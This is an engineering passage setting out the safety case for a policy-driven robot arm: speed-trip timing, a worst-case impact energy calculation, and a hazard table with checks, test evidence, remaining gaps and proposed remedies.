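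The drives cut the motor torque within 10 ms of measuring a tip speed above 0.18 m/s, and the brakes grip 20 ms later. In the worst case, the arm is moving downwards and the motors push at full force:

| Stage | Speed gained | Tip speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed check trips | | 0.18 m/s |
| Motors push for another 10 ms | 0.22 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Box pulls the arm down for 20 ms | 0.04 m/s | 0.44 m/s |

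The peak energy is 0.48 J, just inside the limit. The calculation assumes that springs balance the arm's weight. Without them, gravity would pull on the whole arm while the brakes closed, and a rough estimate gives 0.67 m/s and 1.1 J. Testing only sideways runaways would not reveal this.

The command filter limits the policy to 0.15 m/s, so that normal motion doesn't trip the drives. The safety case then looks like this:

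| Hazard | Limit | Check | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint runs away and hits a hand | 0.49 J | Speed check in the drives | 59 injected runaways in each of the worst postures | Almost no margin; a heavier box would break the limit |
| Policy commands a fast swing | 0.49 J | Command filter, then the speed check | Test program sends reversals, bursts and malformed values | Only two checks apply |
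| Gripper traps a hand against the tray | 140 N | Springs under the tray that give way at 100 N | Load cell pressed into the tray with contact control switched off | A hand between the elbow and the frame |
| Arm hits a face | No contact | Fixed screen and joint end stops | Attempts to drive every part of the arm past the screen | A person who leans around the screen |
| Gripper drops a box | No drop after power loss | Spring-closed gripper | 59 power cuts with the heaviest box | Policy opens the gripper too early |
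| Policy picks up a blade left in a bin | No sharp objects | Inspection of the bins | Records of inspections and of objects found | No check on the robot detects the blade |

The second row needs the closest scrutiny because, with the speed check disabled, only the filter stops a fast command, and with both disabled nothing does. Since a policy's bad commands don't count as a failure, this arm needs three checks to stay safe after losing two. A second speed monitor could be the third if it has its own power supply, reads the sensors on the output side of the gearboxes, and can cut the motor power by a separate path.

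The missing margin in the first row has a simpler remedy. Lowering the trip speed to 0.15 m/s and the commanded speed to 0.12 m/s would reduce the peak energy to about 0.42 J, but each movement would take a quarter longer. The blade needs a different remedy, such as a metal detector where the bins arrive.
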